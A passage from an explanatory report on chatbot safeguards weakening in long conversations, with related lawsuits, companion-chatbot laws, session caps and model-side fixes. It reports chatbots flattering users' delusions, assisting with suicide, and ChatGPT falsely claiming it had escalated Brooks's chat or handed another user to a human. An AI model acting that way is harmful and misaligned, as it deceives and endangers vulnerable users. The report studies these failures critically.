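But a user who is given a hotline number learns that he may need help without being warned about the chatbot's reliability. Each new referral might even strengthen his impression that the safeguards are working. The total also leaves out when the referrals came. Kirgis and colleagues showed in their audit that similar totals can hide very different timing. A hundred referrals spread evenly over the months would help OpenAI's case, but if most came before the final weeks, they would look like the decline that OpenAI itself described.

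The parents say a warning would have led them to prevent or monitor their son's use of the chatbot and would have introduced "necessary skepticism" into his relationship with it.

The first route, warning parents, depends on where the warning appears. Edelson alleges that parents could not see their children's conversations, so a notice above the input box would have reached Adam but not his parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls only after the lawsuit. In early 2025, the realistic ways to reach a parent were a notice at sign-up or a public announcement covered by the press, as happened that August.

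Whether a warning would have helped Adam depends largely on when he saw it. In the autumn of 2024 he was asking about geometry and chemistry and, by his parents' account, had not yet come to depend on ChatGPT. He would have had no reason to resist a warning then, but he might have taken "less reliable in long conversations" to mean wrong answers in chemistry. By the spring the warning would have described his situation exactly, but he would have weighed it against his trust in ChatGPT, which his parents describe as his closest confidant. A warning tied to the length of a thread would probably not have fitted his case either, because he started new threads all the time. The complaint describes thousands of chats over several months, with memory switched on by default.

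The Raines need to prove only that the missing warning was a "substantial factor" in their son's death, which is a lower standard than certainty. They might meet it, especially by arguing that a warning would have led them to intervene. Still, the court orders they request suggest that they expect most of the protection to come from measures other than warnings. Of the eight measures listed at the end of the complaint, one is a prominent warning about psychological dependency. Most of the others would change the product, for example by automatically ending conversations when suicide methods come up, or involve a parent.

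A warning would have a better chance of helping some of the other users in these cases. The attorneys general quote chatbots telling people "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'" and "you're not hallucinating this". Those replies make sense only if the users had voiced some doubt and wanted a second opinion from the chatbot. If the company had told them that its product becomes less trustworthy as conversations lengthen, they might have asked a friend instead.

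A chatbot can also contradict a warning. In a lawsuit over the death of Zane Shamblin, summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message saying it was handing him over to a human, then continued the conversation itself. They describe a four-hour exchange immediately before he died. With a warning in place, a user in that situation would read at the top of the screen that safeguards may weaken, but in the conversation that a person was on the way.

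### What courts have decided so far

The first significant ruling came in a lawsuit against a different company, Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. They went ahead against the company, its founders and Google, as Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* recorded. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

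Whether a chatbot is a product mattered most for a duty to warn, because strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. Character Technologies argued that it offered a service. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for these claims because they focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She also declined, at that point, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, and no jury decided whether Character Technologies should have warned anyone.

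Judge Conway's ruling does not bind the California courts where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending. OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", and courts in the state have split on the same argument about social media. In 2023, one dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service than a product, while another examined each disputed feature separately. If OpenAI wins this point, the strict liability claims could fail, but a negligence claim could survive because a service provider can still be careless.

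On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve of the California cases together in San Francisco, finding them complex enough to manage jointly (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. The twelve include the Raine and Shamblin cases and one brought by Allan Brooks. Lawyers for the first group of plaintiffs told the court that all eight of the original cases allege a failure to warn. Judge Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge could take over and barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime, which delayed any decision on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed a warning.

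That April, federal judge Richard Seeborg came closer to addressing the substance. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case, arguing that the state case covered the same issues.

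He refused on 13 April 2026, partly because the two cases might depend on knowledge of different risks. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that "failure to warn depends on defendants' knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk". Constructive knowledge means what a company ought to have known. He reasoned that the risk of a user harming himself may differ from the risk of his harming somebody else.

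The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, accurately lists this as a defeat of OpenAI's motion to dismiss, but the motion was about which court should hear the dispute. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg found no reason to defer to the state court. He did not decide whether OpenAI knew of either risk or had to warn about it, and the case has since passed to another judge.

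His remark could still matter a good deal for long conversations. If knowledge has to match the particular risk, a plaintiff would need evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the relevant safeguard weakened as conversations grew, and perhaps that it weakened for delusional users as well as suicidal ones. Showing that OpenAI knew its chatbot sometimes gave bad replies would not be enough. OpenAI's post of August 2025 gave only the suicide example, and it appeared three weeks after Soelberg and his mother died. For people harmed since then, knowledge will be much easier to prove, and the argument would shift to whether a post on a company's website counts as a warning.

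Some lawsuits use "failure to warn" to mean failing to alert others about a dangerous user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a Californian woman alleges OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and failed to alert the people named in his chats. Winning these cases would not establish that OpenAI may stay silent about a weakness in its own product.

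### States and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026, after the university shooting, and the state later sued both the company and Altman. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight had filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resembled ones that states had recently settled with Meta. Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia had signed the attorneys general's letter ten months earlier.

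Suits by states could avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. State consumer-protection laws generally allow an attorney general to act against a misleading or unfair practice without proving that a warning would have saved a particular person. A state could argue that advertising safeguards without disclosing when they weaken misleads everyone who signs up, including people who are never harmed. A court would then have to decide how much OpenAI had promised and what it left out, without having to determine what a 16-year-old might have done if warned.

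The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally, is looking at similar questions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

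Private lawsuits have continued. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, again pleads failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence. The organisation announced three more suits in October. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer must tell users that safeguards weaken in long conversations.

Documents may settle the factual questions before any court rules. National Law Review expects the California plaintiffs to demand OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and its records of known risks. Dated test results for GPT-4o, broken down by conversation length, would show what OpenAI knew before April 2025. If no such tests exist, the plaintiffs will have to argue that OpenAI should have run them.

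## The case for interrupting or capping long sessions

If harmful replies become more common as a conversation grows, the argument goes, the company should limit the length of conversations. Unlike a warning, which protects only the people who read it and act on it, a limit applies to everyone who reaches it, including someone who no longer believes anybody except the chatbot.

A session limit can act on the model or on the person. Making users start a new thread removes the earlier text that the model would otherwise reread. Making them stop for the night leaves that text in place but gives them a chance to sleep or talk to someone else. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, worries about the person. In AI Nexus Daily's *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* (2026), he counts "the ability to have an endless correspondence" among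 the risk factors and adds that people may develop a manic episode after using a chatbot for hours through the night. If lost sleep is the cause, better safeguards would not remove this risk.

Companies have a commercial reason to leave conversations open. *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, from Straight Arrow News, cites research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, which suggests that some design choices in many chatbots may be there to keep people engaged for as long as possible. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a study of heavy users led OpenAI's own safety researchers to suggest nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and the idea lapsed for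 months. The study appeared online in March 2025, but ChatGPT's break reminders did not arrive until August. In between, Adam Raine died in April and Allan Brooks's delusions took hold in May.

### Three hundred hours with ChatGPT

Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the conversation at 300 hours, or 10 to 14 hours a day over three to four weeks. Brooks gave up the belief with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

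Gemini was a different model and did not have the previous million words in its context, so we can't tell from his escape which difference mattered. But his escape fits the advice Adler gave after analysing the transcripts. Among other changes, he wants chatbots to gently nudge users to cut long chats short and start fresh ones. A fresh chat would avoid a problem described by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic. In a New York Times article excerpted by Longreads, she said that chatbots deep in a long conversation can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course.

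Adler also tested ChatGPT's messages to Brooks with safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. More than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. These figures are a strong reason to have interrupted the conversation, but weaker evidence that its length was to blame. Agreement that common must have begun fairly early, and a new thread with the same model might have gone the same way.

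The classifiers could provide a better trigger than a message count. Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". If OpenAI had connected it, the software could have interrupted Brooks once the chatbot's agreement became constant, whether at message 40 or message 4,000, without interrupting a programmer's equally long thread. This approach would also produce some false alarms.

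Any such limit has to sit in the software around the model, because the model itself is poorly suited to enforcing it. When Brooks finally demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it told him that it had escalated the conversation and that OpenAI's staff would review it as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

### What the timed-reminder laws require

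Legislators have mostly chosen periodic notices that users can dismiss, which are gentler than a limit. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. China's national rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

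Summaries of these laws conflict. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists "enforcing periodic breaks" among the protections for minors in California's SB 243. But the enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires only a notification, which a minor can close and keep chatting. The requirement also applies only to users the operator knows are minors. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required the notice for every user, so a summary based on that draft would misstate the law's scope.

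The most detailed accounts of the laws elsewhere are Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) on Washington and Oregon, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Law | In force | Interval | Who is covered | Required content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
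| California SB 243 | January 2026 | At least every 3 hours | Known minors | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human | Lawsuits by injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York | November 2025 | At the start, then at least every 3 hours | All users | The AI is a computer program and cannot feel human emotions | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
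| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | At the start, then at least every 3 hours, or hourly for minors | All users | The chatbot is artificial and not human | State consumer-protection law, including private lawsuits |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | At least every 3 hours | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Take a break; the output is artificially generated | Private lawsuits |
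| China, Article 18 | July 2026 | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Time spent; the content is AI-generated | Warnings and correction orders, then fines of up to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) |

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and a tracker by Gluck and Fryc for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, cover the remaining states but differ on Georgia.

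| State | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| Connecticut | Every 3 hours | Hourly |
| Georgia | Every 3 hours | Hourly according to Gluck and Fryc; every 3 hours according to MultiState |
| Idaho, Nebraska | No repeated notice | Every 3 hours |
| Hawaii | No repeated notice | Hourly |

None of the required notices tells users that safeguards weaken, and a company could comply with all of these laws without disclosing anything about how its safeguards perform in long conversations. According to MultiState, the reminders in every state law disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Some also advise taking a break, and China's include the time spent. The closest requirement to a safety warning is a separate Californian rule that companies disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

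The notices mostly tell users that they are talking to software, which many already know. Brooks told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, so he knew this at least by then. A reminder every three hours would not have helped him judge whether his formula was real.

The definitions also leave gaps. New York's law covers an AI system only if it remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that waits to be asked could fall outside it, however much people confide in it. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship, and Gluck thinks this may include multipurpose tools. China's rules exclude work assistants, study tools and services that answer factual questions, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. A product can move from exempt to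 covered without any change in its design. Adam Raine, for example, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. A warning that safeguards weaken in long conversations would need the same protection.

### The clock and the context

Someone who sends one message a minute will have a thread of 360 messages, including replies, when the first three-hour reminder appears. GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval* was already failing more often to discourage self-harm by a similar length. Most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured came within six replies, so even an hourly reminder would come too late to prevent it.

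A timed reminder may also never appear in a long thread. Someone who returns to one thread for 40 minutes every evening may never see a three-hour reminder, even though sending one message a minute would bring the thread to 2,400 messages after a month, counting the chatbot's replies. Someone who asks about recipes, tax and football in a dozen separate threads over one afternoon could see the reminder when almost no context has built up in any of them. Gluck also points out that the Californian law applies to "continuing" interactions but does not define how long a pause must be to reset the timer.

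A user who dismisses a timed reminder continues in the same thread with the same context. The reminder therefore reduces the risk from weakened safeguards only if it persuades the user to leave, and only until they return to the thread. Experiments are needed to test whether reminders persuade users to leave.

Lawmakers could fix much of this by tying the notice to the amount of text in the context instead of the hours elapsed, and by requiring a button that opens a new thread without the old conversation. Software can already measure the length of the context. Timed reminders would still be useful, since people get tired as the hours pass.

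### Hard limits on Bing and Character.AI

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. At the conversation limit, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. It also said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It later raised the conversation limit to six turns.

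Within a week, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, saying that users wanted longer chats back. It kept raising the limits in steps, reaching 30 turns per conversation by that June. A company can therefore impose a cap within days of finding a problem, but it can lift the cap just as quickly when customers complain. Customers who have lost a feature will complain more than those the cap has protected without their noticing.

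Bing was also easy to cap because most people used it to look something up, and five turns were often enough for that. A five-turn limit would make a companion chatbot or a writing assistant close to useless.

Character.AI, which people use mainly for open-ended conversation with invented characters, went further with minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end such chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. The company cited regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content controls work. This reasoning did not depend on safeguards weakening, so evidence that they hold up in long conversations would not undermine it. The two-hour limit applied to the day's total, so users could not get more time by starting a new chat.

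Governments have begun to set their own limits. China requires a special mode for minors that limits usage time. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills to protect children online that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. All such limits depend on identifying who is a minor, so a 16-year-old who passes as an adult avoids them.

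### Senator Markey's bill

In March 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a federal bill, the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, whose findings state that long, multi-turn conversations "degrade safeguards against harmful conversational patterns". If Congress passed the bill, that would become an official finding.

The notice the bill requires does not mention the finding. A company that knows a user is a minor would have to disclose, at the start of every session and at least every 30 minutes, that the user is not talking to a human and that AI generates the content. A teenager would see this notice six times as often as under a law that requires it every three hours, but would learn nothing from it about the problem Congress had declared.

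Its more original measure limits which of a minor's personal data a chatbot may use to shape a reply. The FTC would have to set a "maximum permitted period of use" within a year, and a company could then use only data it had collected in the current session and within that period. The definition of personal data is broad enough to include most of what a logged-in user types. If the FTC chose one hour, a chatbot replying at nine o'clock could draw on what a child had typed in that session since eight, but nothing older. The child could keep chatting, but the oldest messages would continually drop out of use.

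Another clause supports a stricter reading because it describes the period as the time during which a company may collect a minor's data and use it to shape replies in a session. Once the period expired, the company could not process even the child's latest message, so the conversation would have to end. The bill also leaves the FTC to define "session", and the agency's two choices would together determine whether the rule worked as a rolling window or a hard stop.

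Either version would address the failure better than a reminder does, because both would change what the model reads. But the restriction covers the child's data, so the chatbot's earlier replies might stay in the context wherever they did not repeat personal details. If Salmani and Lewis are right that a model tends to continue its own pattern of concessions, those replies may be much of the problem. A company would probably drop both sides of the old conversation, because one side of a transcript makes little sense alone.

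Forgetting can also be dangerous. Suppose a girl mentions suicidal thoughts at four o'clock and returns at eight with a question about painkillers. Under a one-hour window, the model answering her would have no record of what she had said. Elsewhere the bill allows companies to process a minor's messages to identify and address risks of harm, but the clause on shaping replies contains no such exception. A company might therefore be free to flag her first message to its staff but not to let it influence the answer about painkillers. An explicit exception for safety would allow both. OpenAI, by contrast, has been trying to carry signs of danger from one conversation into the next.

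The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the act, and parents could sue for damages, including punitive damages. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. The House has passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, which according to Gluck and Fryc requires a notice every three hours.

### What a limit would cost

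The most common harm from a cap would be lost work. A novelist 300 messages into a draft has a thread full of decisions about characters and plot, and a programmer has one full of earlier attempts and their errors. Either could ask for a summary and carry it into a new thread, but the summary would leave things out. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding and writing help, so a uniform cap would interrupt many people whose long threads carry little risk.

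A cap could make some chatbots less safe. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested five models with the same escalating delusional conversation, cut to three different lengths, and had people grade the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse with more history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and their safety interventions grew stronger as the same material accumulated. The longer history apparently gave these two models more evidence that something was wrong, and clearing it would remove that evidence. A single legal limit for all chatbots would therefore protect users of some models but put users of others at greater risk.

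The worst moment to end a conversation with someone in distress may be just after they have confided in the chatbot. A user who describes a suicide plan and then finds the text box disabled could take this as rejection. Timing also matters because a chatbot's replies can improve later in a conversation. Nolan recounts, from Rolling Stone's reporting, the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective and bipolar disorder who told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him, and only later did it try to calm him and urge him to get help. The later replies did not save him, and police shot him dead the same day, but a cut-off before those replies would have left him with only the encouragement.

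Raine's parents, by contrast, want any conversation about suicide methods to end automatically, and they are surely right when the chatbot has begun to help with a plan. A company could reduce the harm of an abrupt ending by announcing the limit some messages in advance and by transferring a user in crisis to a person competent to help. Adler found that when Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about a "severe psychological impact", the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. China's rules require more of companies. A provider that detects a threat to someone's life must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

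The easiest way to get around a cap is to open a new thread. If the cap is meant to clear the context, a new thread does that too, unless the chatbot's memory carries over earlier conversations. According to the programmer Simon Willison, by May 2025 ChatGPT was inserting a detailed summary of a user's previous conversations into every new chat, so a cap would work fully only with memory switched off. If the cap is meant to make the person rest, a new thread defeats it, and the company has to count time across all threads, as Character.AI did.

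A determined user can still go to a competitor's chatbot. Switching ended the problem for Brooks, but someone looking for a model that will agree would restart it where the first company can no longer see it.

A hard limit makes most sense for minors using companion chatbots, who have little work to lose and whose conversations are the kind in which models drift. For adults, a prompt to start a new conversation when the current one shows signs of trouble would interrupt far fewer people unnecessarily than a hard limit would. The company would still need to explain why the prompt appeared. Without an explanation, a user attached to the old conversation would have good reason to paste it into the new one.

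## The case for changing the model and its defaults instead

Supporters of changing the model and its defaults object that a warning or a prompt to start a new thread leaves the user to deal with a fault in the developer's product. OpenAI can retrain its model, but a user 300 messages into a conversation can only decide whether to continue. A warning also requires users in crisis to judge the chatbot's reliability when they are least able to, whereas a better model would protect them without any effort on their part. Product law also generally favors a safer design over a warning about a dangerous one.

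This argument is only as good as the repairs. One that half works could give users more confidence than the product deserves.

### Training on long conversations

To repair long-conversation failure, a developer can extend safety training beyond short prompts and reward good replies late in a thread, including threads where the model has already behaved badly, so that the model learns to break with its own earlier messages. (Lu and colleagues' activation capping is an experimental alternative that leaves the training alone.)

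OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, 38 days after admitting that safeguards can weaken. The results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compare the new version with the 15 August version of GPT-5, except in the last column.

| Subject | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Compliance on hard tests, August | Compliance on hard tests, October | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
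|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

A non-compliant reply is one that falls short of OpenAI's own guidelines. For the hard tests, OpenAI chose more than 1,000 conversations on each subject that were likely to draw bad replies, and used software to grade the results. It cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

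To test long conversations, OpenAI built a separate set of difficult cases from real-world scenarios and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It did not say how many conversations it used or whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. OpenAI illustrated the result with conversations "asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide". If the 95% comes from those conversations, it measures whether the models actively help with harm, not how they handle delusions or whether they fail to make referrals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, lists scores by subject but not by conversation length.

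Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described the company's hard tests as typically "very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". The 27% in the table therefore seems to largely reflect performance in long conversations. In the month OpenAI said its safeguards could "sometimes" be less reliable, its default model would have failed nearly three-quarters of these cases. However, OpenAI chose the cases because they were difficult, and it created the test only afterwards.

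GPT-5.1 Instant, released 40 days after the October update, also lost some of that update's gains. It scored 88.3% on mental health, down from its predecessor's 94.4%, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. The failure rate doubled on the first test and nearly quadrupled on the second, though OpenAI called the changes slight. Early measurements from live traffic, with wide margins of error, suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance.

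Comparing scores across documents is risky too. The August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in the October document and 68.8% in the November one, so OpenAI must have changed something about the test.

In results Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of scenarios with several turns. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. Anthropic judged the longer scenarios by more criteria, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so the gap between each model's two scores doesn't measure how much its safeguards weakened. But a company that tested only single messages would have seen a difference of 1.4 percentage points between the models, instead of the 30 points found in the longer scenarios.

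Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations about mental health struggles that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. Models can evidently learn to respond appropriately even after poor replies earlier in a conversation, at least on this subject.

Anthropic's models did much worse in a similar test of sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction, but it acknowledged significant room for improvement. It said it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Training a model to disagree can make it less pleasant to talk to, and users' attachment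 is worth money to the companies that make chatbots. The Decoder notes that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

### Classifiers that read the whole thread

A developer can add a classifier without retraining the chatbot. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicide risk, including in fiction, and displays a banner with helplines when it finds them. Because the classifier is separate from the model, the banner can appear even when the model's replies have stopped mentioning help.

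OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its software flags possible threats, and trained staff then read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This approach suits risks that no single message reveals.

Giving a classifier the whole conversation at once may not be enough, because the filters tested in *LongGuard* missed most unsafe material when harmless text surrounded it. A company could instead scan short sections of the conversation and add up the results.

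The harder problem is that real emergencies are rare, so most alarms would be false. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In 10,000 messages, a classifier that judges 99% correctly would probably catch the one real case but also raise about 100 false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it only displays a banner. If it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, strangers read the private messages of about 100 people who are fine. Raising the threshold for an alarm would spare many of those people, but the classifier would miss more of the subtler cases.

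### Routing a conversation to another model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the admission, announced a quicker repair. The company already had a router, software that chooses which model writes each reply. When the system detected acute distress, the router would now override the user's choice of model and send the message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In a post that September, quoted by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would disclose the active model "when asked".

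Routing can help users of older models immediately, but only if the router detects their distress. The new model also receives the whole conversation, including the earlier model's bad replies. In a similar situation, Anthropic tested models taking over troubled conversations, and the success rate ranged from 36% to 91%.

The replacement may not be safer. On the mental health test in OpenAI's November document, GPT-5 Thinking, the kind of reasoning model OpenAI had in mind, scored 46.6%, compared with 25.1% for the August default and 94.4% for the October default. For users who expressed an intention to harm themselves, the reasoning model did better than the October default, by 95.9% to 89.3%. If OpenAI kept sending both suicidal and delusional users to this kind of model, it may have helped the suicidal users but made things worse for the delusional ones.

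Many paying customers hated the router. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and reports that users could not turn the router off. The Decoder reports that even harmless romantic language sometimes changed the chatbot's behaviour, which made people feel that it treated ordinary storytelling as risky. A visible label on rerouted replies would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about false alarms.

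In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, which also removed the protection for distressed users. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, but it also points to the cost of the router, which had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI justified losing the safeguard by saying that its new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. That is plausible given how much the October default had improved on mental health, but subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router.

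### Safety summaries

One of the fixes OpenAI announced in May 2026 addresses danger that spans several conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, about an earlier warning sign. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

Summaries make fresh threads safer, because the old replies disappear from the context but the warning sign can stay.

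OpenAI tested these updates on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe reply. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

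OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate can't have been above 67%, or the improved rate would exceed 100%, so before the update the model missed the intended reply in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. That was more than six months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in October. The tests were different, so both results can be true, but anyone who had read only the October figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

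In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a crime novelist as a threat across multiple conversations. OpenAI did not say how long it keeps the summaries or whether users can read and correct them. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a delusion like Allan Brooks's, which involved no threat to anyone, might never produce one.

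### Claude's hidden reminders and closed chats

As a conversation grows, the developer's standing instructions become a smaller part of what the model reads. According to Noqta, a technology site, Anthropic has responded by repeating instructions about the user's wellbeing once a conversation passes a certain length. The reminder goes to the model, so the user doesn't have to notice or follow it.

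Some users noticed the reminders anyway. One, quoted in an opinion piece in UX Magazine, said their long conversations kept turning into discussions of the reminders, "essentially making Claude unusable for extended conversation". A few complaints can't show how common this was, but a reminder triggered only by length will reach many people whose conversations are going well.

Claude also began telling users to go to sleep. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who said that it often did so at about 8:30 in the morning, although others found the advice thoughtful. Noqta attributes this behavior to the wellbeing instructions and the reminders, whereas Fortune considered a deliberate wellbeing feature unlikely. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. If the app issued break reminders, it could check the time first.

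Claude's replies to people in crisis have held up better. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, tested Claude in March and found that it kept offering crisis resources after testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

Some Claude models can also end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company built this feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, for use against persistent abuse. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so the feature doesn't cover many of the most dangerous long conversations. A user can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there with most of the old context intact.

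OpenAI announced a more relevant version in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well this works. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including the number of chats it ends automatically (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

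### Defaults that need no new training

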